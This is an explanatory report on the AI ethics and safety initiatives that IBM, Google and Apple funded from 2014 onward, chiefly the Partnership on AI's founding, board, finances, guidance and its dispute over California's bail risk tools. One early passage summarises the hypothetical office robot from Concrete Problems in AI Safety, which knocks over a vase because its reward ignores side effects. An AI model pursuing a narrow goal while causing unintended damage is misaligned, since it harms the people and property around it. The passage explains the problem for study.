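# AI ethics and safety initiatives funded by IBM, Google and Apple in the late 2010s

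## What were these initiatives, and why did they appear when they did?

IBM, Google and Apple set up or paid for a range of artificial intelligence (AI) ethics and safety initiatives between 2014 and 2020, most of them after 2016. These were organisations, published rules, advisory boards, research teams, free software and grants, and their stated purpose was to make AI fair, trustworthy and safe. The AI was mostly machine learning, in which a program derives a rule from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The initiatives amounted to self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and applies to itself, without legal force. Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon acted similarly in the same years.

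### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is work on the harms that AI systems do to people and society, such as discrimination, surveillance and loss of privacy. A standard example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, compared COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the defendants' arrests over the following two years. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted 5 and above as higher risk. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the program rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of the white ones. Among defendants who did reoffend, it rated 48% of the white ones as low risk, against 28% of the Black ones. Higher-risk ratings were about equally accurate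 for both groups (63% for Black defendants, 59% for white), so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen little wrong.

AI safety is work on making AI systems do what their designers intend, including systems far more capable than those of the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the hypothetical example of an office robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on keeping the vase intact. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets and many other things that nobody thought to list. The robot can cause damage without malfunctioning, because the goal it was given leaves out most of what its designers care about.

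*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts that AI safety and AI ethics both began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s, but the two fields drew on different people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who worried that a superhumanly intelligent machine might destroy humanity, and to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing such catastrophes as a moral priority. It traces ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to ask what was wrong with its objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served and what old inequalities the data reflected.

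Safety and ethics research also had different donors. Elon Musk gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015. Stop Killer Robots reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, would distribute the money as grants. Donors to ethics research included the philanthropies behind a $27 million fund launched in January 2017.

AI ethics and AI safety remained largely separate fields. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of the links were between researchers in the same field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers from the two fields and classed 95.4% as not engaging with the other field. That figure probably overstates the hostility, since a paper on a narrow technical problem counts as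 disengaged if it keeps to its subject. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other field.

The companies paid little attention to the division between fairness and safety. Google's 2018 principles put "unfair bias" second and "safety" third in a single list, and the five companies that founded a joint body in 2016 announced that it would study both fairness and the "robustness of the technology". There was a technical reason to group them. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, argued that the two problems are related because in both an engineer tries to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that it will not occur. But grouping them also meant that a company could announce work on "ethics and safety" and spend nearly all the money on one of them.

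### Forms of initiative and what each could compel

The best-known initiative was the Partnership on AI (PAI), which Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in September 2016. PAI is a multi-stakeholder body, in which companies, charities and universities sit together and none formally commands the others. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that it would do research and recommend best practices, and that it did not intend to lobby governments. PAI cannot force a member to change a product, though its recommendations can embarrass a member that ignores them, particularly if the member's own staff helped to write them. By renouncing lobbying, the founders also closed one route by which a recommendation might have become law.

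AI principles are rules that a company publishes and says its AI work will follow. TechRepublic reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, presented three, on purpose, transparency and skills, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017. Google followed in June 2018 with seven objectives and four kinds of application that it would not pursue, and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". A company interprets and enforces its own principles and may rewrite them, but outsiders and employees can quote them when the company doesn't follow them.

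The number of published AI principles grew quickly. An analysis cited in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) covered 36 prominent sets, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A wider review, cited in *Accountability in AI* (2021), found 84 sets by 2019. Private companies had written 23% of them and government agencies 21%, so the trend was not confined to industry. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) says that such texts can inspire lawmakers, but that they are not binding and are often too abstract to guide a decision.

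A company decides how much power its advisory board has. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) first reported that Google agreed to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. Three years later The Guardian still could not find out who sat on it. A secret board cannot put public pressure on the company, but DeepMind's separate panel for its health projects could, because its members were unpaid and free to speak publicly. IBM set up its AI Ethics Board inside the company, under its chief privacy officer and its head of AI ethics. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) gives that board's remit as to "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)". Executives on an internal board may be able to stop a project, while outside advisers can usually only object or resign, but the executives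 answer to the same management as the people responsible for the project.

In-house research teams had closer access to engineers and products than any outsider, and Google had several. *PAIR* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2017) announced a group to study and redesign how people interact with AI systems. DeepMind had a technical safety team and, from October 2017, a unit called Ethics & Society. Researchers on these teams could publish findings and persuade colleagues, but they had no general authority over product managers, and their employer set their budget.

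Free software tools were the least binding of these initiatives. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for detecting bias in AI systems, and Google's What-If Tool, which lets developers probe how a trained model behaves, were available to anyone, but no developer had to use them or act on the results. According to *Accountability in AI*, such tools did little to quiet criticism of the companies' own uses of AI.

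Grants to outsiders were different because the recipients did not report to the company's managers. DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit planned to fund research as well as conduct it, and IBM backed a technology ethics laboratory at the University of Notre Dame. A grant can pay for criticism that an employee would hesitate to write, but it gives the recipient no power over the donor, who chooses whom to support and whether to renew.

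### Timeline

| Date | Company | Initiative | Form | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google | DeepMind ethics and safety board (agreed) | Advisory board, internal | Ensure that nobody abuses DeepMind's technology |
| June 2016 | Google | DeepMind health review panel (first meeting) | Advisory board, public | Oversee health projects, including work with NHS hospitals |
| September 2016 | Google, IBM | Partnership on AI | Body shared with rivals | Formulate best practices and advance public understanding of AI |
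| January 2017 | Apple | Joins the Partnership on AI | Body shared with rivals | As above |
| January 2017 | IBM | Principles for the "cognitive era" | AI principles | Guide the technology's entry into the world "in a safe way" |
| July 2017 | Google | People + AI Research (PAIR) | In-house research team | Study and redesign how people interact with AI |
| October 2017 | Google | DeepMind Ethics & Society | In-house research team, with grants | Help technologists put ethics into practice and help society direct AI's effects |
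| May 2018 | IBM | Principles for Trust and Transparency | AI principles | Augment human intelligence, leave data with their creator, make AI explainable |
| June 2018 | Google | AI Principles | AI principles | Govern research, product development and business decisions |
| September 2018 | IBM | AI Fairness 360 | Free software | Detect and reduce bias in AI systems |
| September 2018 | Google | What-If Tool | Free software | Let developers examine a model's behaviour |
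| March 2019 | Google | Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Advisory board, external | Advise on hard questions arising under the AI Principles |
| By 2019 | IBM | AI Ethics Board | Advisory board, internal | Guide the ethical development and use of AI by IBM and its clients |
| 2020 | IBM | Rome Call for AI Ethics (signatory) | Principles shared with others | Promote an ethical approach to AI |
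| 2020 | IBM | Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab | Grant to a university | Study ethical questions that technology raises |

Apple enters the table once, as a member of a body that its competitors had founded.

### Why the initiatives came when they did

AI had improved sharply by the time these initiatives appeared. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, cut the best error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%. By 2016 it powered the speech recognition in Apple's Siri and Google Now, and Parloff counted more than $6 billion of investment in AI start-ups since 2014. The founders of PAI were competing hard for this market, and they all needed customers to trust the product. Amazon's representative gave "customer trust" as a reason for the partnership. In *Learning to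 trust AI systems*, IBM preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", for systems that enhance human thought rather than replicate it.

Concerns about AI grew as the technology succeeded. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who became co-chair of the Partnership on AI (PAI), and the Stanford student Ethan Fast examined thirty years of *New York Times* articles on AI. They found that coverage had grown sharply since 2009 and was optimistic on balance, but that fears about loss of control, ethics and jobs had increased, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

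Researchers inside the companies shared some of those fears. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, reports more than 70 early signatories, including all three founders of DeepMind; over 8,000 people eventually signed. Conn's *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016) lists six leaders of the new PAI. Four of them, Horvitz, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Francesca Rossi of IBM, appear among the prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Several of PAI's leaders had therefore asked for such work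 before their employers had a joint programme to promote, although public relations may explain why the companies paid for it.

Press findings in 2016 shifted attention towards present harms. ProPublica investigated COMPAS, another company's product, but *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) named the work of the investigation's lead reporter, Julia Angwin, first among the research that had shown the field's importance. Google had also been embarrassed in 2015, when its photo service labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas". The White House report used a similar error to show how a model can score well on a large test and still make a mistake that any person would have caught.

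That report, published in October 2016, came from a government inquiry that had run all summer, with five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. Most commenters thought broad regulation of AI was inadvisable at that time, and the report favored adapting existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft. It also concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. A second report, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed in December. PAI's founders announced the partnership two weeks before the October report appeared, so the inquiry may have prompted them, but the report cannot have. Companies had good reason to expect that governments would return to the subject, and Rometty said at Davos that "there will be regulations and rules".

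In 2018 the companies came under pressure from their own staff. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage. On 7 June, Digital Trends reported, chief executive Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles, which ruled out weapons. Outside the companies, the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned that year against Amazon's sale of face recognition to police. Of the explanations for the timing, staff pressure has the clearest evidence, because the principles address the employees' complaint, but it explains only the later initiatives. The earliest, DeepMind's board, came out of a private deal. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian that Google's offer was, to his knowledge, not the highest, and that its promise of a board was part of the reason DeepMind accepted.

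### Four tests

Stating an aim is easy, so judging these initiatives requires looking at who funds them, who makes the decisions, what the researchers study, and what changes as a result.

A sponsor who can stop paying has influence without giving orders, so it matters how much a company pays, how long it has committed to paying, and whether the terms are public. The founders of PAI pledged money for several years but did not disclose how much. Decision-making is a separate matter, since a company may fund a body generously and leave it alone, or ignore a panel it doesn't pay. It matters there whether anyone outside the company's management can delay, change or stop a piece of work.

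The choice of subject shows whether money for "ethics and safety" went to ethics, safety or both, and whether researchers examined their sponsor's own products or only AI in general. The test of results is the hardest to meet. A company can produce reports, toolkits and new committees without changing how it operates. Better evidence would be that it withdrew a product, refused a contract, or kept a rule even after the rule began to cost it money.

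## Who founded, governs and pays for the Partnership on AI?

The Partnership on AI is the one initiative in which IBM, Google and Apple all took part. It publishes its board rules and, as an American charity, has to file a public tax return every year, so outsiders can examine its finances and decisions more closely than those of a company's internal committee.

### The founding

The five founding companies announced PAI on 28 September 2016 at the New York headquarters of Watson, IBM's AI business. Horvitz of Microsoft and Suleyman of DeepMind were the interim co-chairs. Conn lists Rossi of IBM, LeCun of Facebook, Greg Corrado of Google and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon among the leaders.

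According to the founders' press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), members would do research together and publish it under an open licence to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices. Each founder would contribute money and research resources, and people from outside the companies would hold half the seats on the board. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, also gave some weight to "breaking down barriers between AI teams across leading companies".

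Members also agreed to eight tenets. Most are broad: AI should benefit as many people as possible, researchers should be accountable to a wide range of stakeholders, and people should be able to understand how AI systems work. The sixth is more specific, committing members to protect privacy and security, to make AI robust and reliable, and to oppose uses of AI "that would violate international conventions or human rights". But according to Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, members only "believe in and endeavor to uphold" these statements, so a company accused of violating one can always argue that it tried to uphold it.

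The promise not to lobby governments barely limited the founders, since, as Xconomy noted, each kept plenty of lobbying power of its own. The promise also allowed PAI to advise governments. Horvitz expected PAI's research to help regulators find the particular uses of AI where rules might be appropriate. Terah Lyons, PAI's first executive director, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that PAI was not a lobbying organisation but intended to be "a resource to policymakers" (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). PAI has since moved closer to lawmaking. It held its first policy forum in 2023, and according to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, it helped draft a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act in 2025.

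### Apple's entry and the first full board

Apple was not part of the launch. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016) quoted Horvitz as saying that the founders had been in discussions with Apple and that it was "enthusiastic about this effort". On 27 January 2017 PAI announced that Apple had joined as a founding member. In a statement reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), PAI said that Apple had collaborated with the group since before the launch and was now formalising its membership.

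Apple's director was Tom Gruber, who led development of its voice assistant, Siri. Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, quoted him as hoping to advance AI "while protecting the privacy and security of consumers". Vanian also suggested that competitors had a commercial reason to cooperate, since all of them would gain from countering negative public attitudes to AI.

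PAI named its first six independent directors on the same day:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*
- Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
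- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, a philanthropy
- Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who until that month had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers

The six independent directors joined Gruber, Corrado, Herbrich, Horvitz, LeCun and Rossi, and all twelve had equal voting rights. "Independent" meant that a director did not work for one of the six companies, not that they were critical of the industry. Only Rose came from a group that mainly campaigned for people's rights, and Amodei's employer was itself building advanced AI.

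### How the board works

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The founding companies' directors represent their employers and serve limited terms. Google and DeepMind share one seat, which is meant to rotate between them every year but has done so less often. The tax returns list DeepMind's Thore Graepel for 2019 and 2020, Google's Corrado for 2021, and DeepMind's Ben Coppin for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

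The board approves PAI's overall research plan and strategy, appoints its chief executive, and must approve each new partner (PAI's word for a member). It does not decide what an individual project investigates or concludes. PAI says this rule stops directors from dictating results that conflict with the founding companies' profits.

Below the board, staff and partners do the work together. In the first years, partners chose which working groups to join, and each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. Lyons told Congress that partners would "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". Companies had no difficulty lending staff, but she acknowledged that charities found it hard to take part because their contribution was often voluntary. She said that PAI was developing a programme to support them.

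The board has not always had equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. PAI's return for 2018 lists six from the company side but only three from the non-profit side, Furman, Rose and Sears. Amodei, Kambhampati and Mulligan were no longer listed, and the first replacements appear in the return for 2019. The imbalance was probably due to vacancies, and by about 2021 Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team* showed six non-profit directors again. A later list, from before the changes of 2025, has nine directors on each side if the BBC is counted as a non-profit and OpenAI, which had supplied an independent director in 2017, as a company.

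### The money

The six founding companies, including Apple, first supported PAI with multi-year grants. Every for-profit partner now contributes annually, while non-profits pay no dues. PAI treats its main corporate funding as gifts that it may spend on anything within its mission. The companies receive no goods or services in return, and PAI says this prevents them from having "undue influence" on its agenda or on particular programmes.

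That describes the legal arrangement accurately, but companies do get something from membership. An older version of Partnership on AI's *About Us* called the payments "membership dues", and the current version invites partners to join "exclusive working groups" and voice their views in debates about AI governance. Non-profits get these opportunities without paying, so companies are not exactly buying them, but only the founding companies had a board seat from the start. SiliconANGLE reported in 2017 that Apple received the right to appoint a director "in exchange for its backing".

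The yearly totals come from PAI's Form 990 tax returns, as collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. Net assets are what PAI owns minus what it owes.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
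| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

PAI took in $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million, probably partly because American charities normally record a multi-year grant as revenue when the donor promises it. PAI then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, totaling $7.3 million. This looks more like spending down its founders' initial grants than a financial crisis. But annual contributions did not grow enough to replace those grants until 2024, when they rose from $5.9 million to $8.4 million.

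The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a small organisation. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports 28 employees, and pay and benefits made up 69% of spending. PAI spent $52.4 million over eight years.

The returns show how much PAI relies on large donors, but not how much IBM, Google or Apple gave. To decide whether a charity has broad support, the American tax authority counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years. For PAI in 2020–2024, that limit was about $701,000 per donor. PAI received $33.3 million in gifts, of which $15.0 million came from amounts above the limit. Large donors therefore supplied more than 45% of the money, because the $15.0 million excludes the first $701,000 from each of them. Some of these donors may be foundations, so this figure cannot be taken as the companies' share.

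The Partnership on AI (PAI) reported that 53% of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a $750,000 grant made in 2025 to last a little over three years. The Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society* records $550,000 between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, PAI also received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a coalition of philanthropies.

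Foundations can attach conditions that PAI does not accept with its main corporate funding. Ford's grant, for instance, was for a programme on openness and transparency in AI. Directors from outside the companies are not always independent of the donors, because foundation staff have also sat on the non-profit side of the board. Sears of MacArthur was vice-chair until 2023, and Lori McGlinchey of Ford was a director in 2024.

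### What the rules protect against

Equal seats prevent the companies from outvoting everyone else, and a single company had only one vote in twelve on the 2017 board and one in eighteen on the later one. But nine votes out of eighteen are not a majority, so either side can block the other's proposals if its directors vote together. This veto favours whichever side is content with things as they are, which will often be the companies on questions about how companies should behave.

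A company that gives PAI unearmarked money, as Google does, can't cancel the budget of a particular project that embarrasses it, but it could give less the following year, or nothing. PAI's savings protect it against such cuts, but they have shrunk. At the end of 2018, its net assets would have covered nearly two years of work at the next year's rate of spending. At the end of 2024, they equalled about ten months of spending. Philanthropic funding has grown, so PAI could now survive the loss of one company's gift, but it would struggle to replace them all. The public returns omit donors' names, so readers can't tell from them whether a company has ever cut its gift in response to a finding.

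Company directors have no say over a project's conclusions, but they hold half the votes on the research plan that determines which projects exist. Lyons described PAI's activities as "deliberately determined by its Partners". The early plan had six themes: safety-critical AI, fairness and accountability, labour and the economy, collaboration between people and AI, AI's influence on society, and AI for social good. Several of these were awkward for the founders, particularly fairness and jobs, but none was about military contracts, which Google's staff would protest against in 2018. The omission is weak evidence of company influence, since a new body with three working groups can't cover everything, but the rules would not have prevented such influence.

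The board can refuse an applicant, but the published rules set no penalty for a partner that ignores a recommendation or breaks a tenet. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned in 2020 because it thought PAI was not changing the companies. The lack of penalties left the companies in full control of their own products, which is probably why they could accept the rest of the design, including giving up control over what PAI publishes.

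### Leadership and membership in 2026

A company employee chaired PAI for most of its first decade. Horvitz went from co-chair to chair and served until October 2023, when Jerremy Holland succeeded him (Partnership on AI, 2023). Holland is Apple's director of AI research and had replaced Gruber on the board in November 2018. Apple, the last of the six companies to join, thus held the most senior position for more than two years. In 2026 Holland's term ended and Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, became chair. PAI named two vice-chairs with him, Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One, an American bank, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. Natarajan had earlier sat on the board for Amazon.

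Google's seat is the easiest to confirm. In 2025 Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, took over from Coppin.

IBM may no longer have a director on the board. Rossi, who had represented IBM since the founding, left in 2025. The Partnership on AI announced three new directors that year, including Roslyn Docktor, IBM's vice-president for technology and science policy. But its *Annual Report 2025* counts only two new board members, King and the labour specialist Christina Colclough, and does not mention Docktor. She may have left quickly or never taken the seat. Her selection was still notable because Rossi was an AI researcher, while Docktor runs IBM's public policy agenda and has testified before legislators.

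It is also unclear whether Apple still has a seat on the board. Holland is now "Chair Emeritus", and the 2026 announcement named no other director from Apple. Holland may have remained a full director, as Horvitz did when he received the same title in 2023.

All three companies were still partners at the end of 2025. Google is listed three times, as Google, DeepMind and Google.org, its charitable arm. All three companies presumably still pay, since PAI expects a contribution from every for-profit partner each year, but PAI does not publish the amounts. They make up a much smaller share of the membership than they once did. PAI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* reports that it had more than 50 member organisations in its early years and more than 150 by July 2026, including some of the industry's critics, such as the ACLU and the AI Now Institute.

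PAI's leaders have remained close to the founding companies. PAI gave its 2025 ChangeMaker awards to Holland and Rossi, who had both represented founding companies on its board. The 2026 awards, announced in October, went to James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Verity Harding, who had been PAI's treasurer while she worked at DeepMind.

PAI has adopted a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 centred on trust across the chain of companies that build and use AI, with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. It is also starting a public "Global AI Progress Hub", where organisations will record what they have done to make AI responsible, and a yearly report on whether those actions have had any effect. A working group of PAI partners and outsiders will guide the report. This is a more direct attempt to check on companies than anything in the founding rules,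 but it relies on companies to volunteer the information.

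## What did the Partnership on AI produce, and did its members change?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) cannot compel its members to act, so its influence depends on whether companies use what it publishes. PAI says its first working groups date from 2018. They covered four of the six themes in its early plan: fairness, safety, labour and AI's influence on society. Since then PAI has mostly produced written guidance, along with a public database and SafeLife, a set of software tests for learning systems.

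### Guidance, documentation and a database

ABOUT ML is a guide to documenting machine learning systems. Teams that follow it record facts that later users would otherwise have to guess, such as the source of the training data and the system's intended purpose. A hospital considering a diagnostic program could then see, for example, that the developers had tested it only on adults. The United Nations' humanitarian office, the software company Intuit and the drug-safety company Biologit ran pilots. None of the three was a founder of PAI. The White House cited ABOUT ML in its AI Bill of Rights in 2022.

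The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects reports of AI failures so that developers can look up what has already gone wrong with systems like theirs. PAI says it contains more than 1,000 reports. Developers can use it to learn what kinds of failure have occurred, but not how common they are, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented AI incidents are increasing, which could reflect wider use of AI, closer attention to it, or worse systems.

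PAI's guidance on data enrichment concerns the people who label, sort and check data used to train AI, for instance by marking every pedestrian in a street photograph. Some are independent contractors on crowdsourcing platforms, some work for subcontractors, and some are full-time employees. In autumn 2020 PAI held five weeks of workshops with more than 30 people from the trade, according to Sama, a labelling company that took part. The resulting white paper, published in 2021, covers the decisions a company makes when it buys this work, from choosing a supplier to running a pilot and checking quality. These decisions affect workers' conditions. For example, a pilot can show how long a task takes, which a company needs to know to set a fair payment per task.

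The Synthetic Media Framework, launched in 2023 with ten supporters, covers images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. It gives recommendations to organisations that build the tools, create media with them, or distribute the results. Supporters must write a case study of how they applied the framework, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report*. This obligation is firmer than those in the Partnership's tenets, because anyone can check whether a supporter has published its case study.

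PAI also claims some credit for its members' work elsewhere. It says conversations at its 2019 members' meeting inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a separate body that develops ways to record where a piece of media came from.

### The dispute over California's bail law

PAI's best-documented internal dispute was about criminal justice. In 2018 California passed Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), which would have abolished cash bail, the money that a defendant pays to stay out of jail before trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explained that every county would instead have had to classify each arrested person as a low, medium or high risk of missing a court date or, before trial, committing another crime that endangered the public.

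A pretrial risk score comes from a statistical formula. Its developers use records of past defendants to measure how strongly features such as criminal history or answers to a questionnaire correlated with missed court dates or new arrests, and they give each feature a weight. When court staff enter a new defendant's details, the formula combines the weighted features into a score, and fixed thresholds convert the score into a category. Under S.B. 10, a panel would have set the thresholds. By lowering the threshold for "high", the panel could have increased the number of people held in jail without changing anyone's score.

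The categories are easy to misread. A judge might assume that the top level of a five-level scale means a risk of at least 80%. Laurel Eckhouse and colleagues, whose work PAI cites, found that only 35% of defendants at the highest level of one such tool missed court or were rearrested before trial.

A deeper problem is that courts want to predict crime, but their records show arrests. Suppose that 20% of defendants from each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence before trial, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The records will show rearrest rates of 10% and 5%. A formula based on those records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky and will seem accurate when its developers test it against more arrest records. Something like this happens with marijuana in the United States, where police arrest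 Black Americans much more often than white Americans although the two groups use it at similar rates.

The main account of the dispute is Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019), which argues more broadly that technology companies promoted AI ethics to avoid legal restrictions. Ochigame worked as a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member. He was a participant and a critic, and he disclosed that he had volunteered for Critical Resistance, one of the groups campaigning against the expansion of jails.

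By his account, PAI's staff asked academic members in November 2018 to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council of California, which was writing the rules for applying S.B. 10. The law required the council to deal with "implicit bias" in the tools. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," the staff wrote, although PAI had told Congress seven months earlier that it was not a lobbying organisation.

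Ochigame is the only public source for what the draft contained, and he mostly describes it through his colleagues' reactions. One wrote that the draft seemed to validate risk assessment by "emphasizing the issue as a technical one" that better data could solve. Ochigame also lists the subjects PAI's statement covered, but his wording closely matches a press release PAI issued the following April, so the list is better evidence of the final text than of the draft.

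Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their own research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, because arrests, convictions and prison terms are poor evidence of how a person behaves, and they believed no adjustment for "fairness" would solve that. They also objected to what their membership did for PAI. One of them wrote that "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI," and argued that the presence of such organisations legitimised the companies' position. The ACLU's Carol Rose had a vote on the board, so the claim is formally an overstatement, but the board did not write the statement.

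The researchers urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to leave PAI publicly and form a rival alliance. Ito agreed with part of the complaint. He told a hedge-fund manager that PAI's members "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that don't seem to work well, such as bail scores. In January 2019, Ochigame writes, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said their original intentions had been better. The Media Lab stayed in PAI, and Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) still lists it as a partner.

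### What PAI published

PAI released its findings in April 2019 as Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. By then the staff had widened the subject from California to the whole country. Between 30 and 40 member organisations had suggested changes or written parts of the text. It sets ten minimum requirements for anyone who uses these tools:

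1. The training data must measure what the tool claims to predict, such as crime and not just arrests.
2. Developers must measure bias in the formula and reduce it. Leaving out race is not enough, because other questions, such as how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, can stand in for it.
3. A tool must give separate scores for separate outcomes. A person who misses court for lack of childcare needs different treatment from one who is likely to commit a crime.
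4. Judges, lawyers and defendants must be able to understand a prediction and how the tool reached it.
5. The tool must show how uncertain it is. A 60% risk that could be anywhere from 30% to 90% tells a judge much less than one between 55% and 65%.
6. Everyone who uses the scores must have training in their limits.
7. Policymakers, not developers, must make the policy choices, including where to set the thresholds.
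8. Outside researchers must be able to examine the design and the training data, so governments must not use tools that companies keep as trade secrets.
9. Courts must keep records that let a defendant check and contest a score.
10. Governments must pay for and publish regular independent audits.

Meeting the second requirement means choosing between two aims, and no technical improvement can remove that choice. A developer might want a 60% score to mean the same risk for every racial group, and might also want people who would not reoffend to face the same chance of a wrongly high score in every group. PAI's staff explained that criminal justice data generally make it impossible to achieve both, because recorded reoffending rates differ between groups. ProPublica criticized COMPAS for failing to meet the second aim, while COMPAS's developers had designed it to meet the first.

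Ochigame wrote that PAI answered its critics with a "meek concession", a sentence saying that many experts believe nobody should be jailed on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. He thought the companies gave up nothing by this, since none of PAI's major firms sold pretrial risk tools. The sentence appears in Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), the press release that accompanied the findings, but Ochigame left out a stronger recommendation in the paragraph before it. There, PAI advised policymakers either to "avoid using risk assessments altogether for decisions to incarcerate" or to find ways to meet the ten requirements.

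The second option was also demanding. PAI's staff wrote that they did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points, and that the first requirement would take major new data collection. They also wanted legislators to compare the tools with other possible reforms of the justice system, not just with cash bail. This answered an argument often made for the tools, that a flawed score might still be better than a flawed judge.

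The published text was therefore much more critical than the draft Ochigame described. His group may have caused some of the change, and he says the staff added the sentence about hearings in response to criticism. But PAI still did not oppose the tools. It reported that its members disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify jailing someone without an individual hearing, and it suggested that courts might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically.

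PAI's compromise text named the conditions for using a risk assessment tool without deciding whether anyone could meet them, so groups with different positions could endorse it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights research group, said that no American jurisdiction was close to meeting the ten requirements. In Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, a coalition that included the group had told the Judicial Council to modify its rules substantially. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had supported pretrial risk assessment for years, also agreed with PAI's principles, and recommended "validated, evidence-based" tools in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019).

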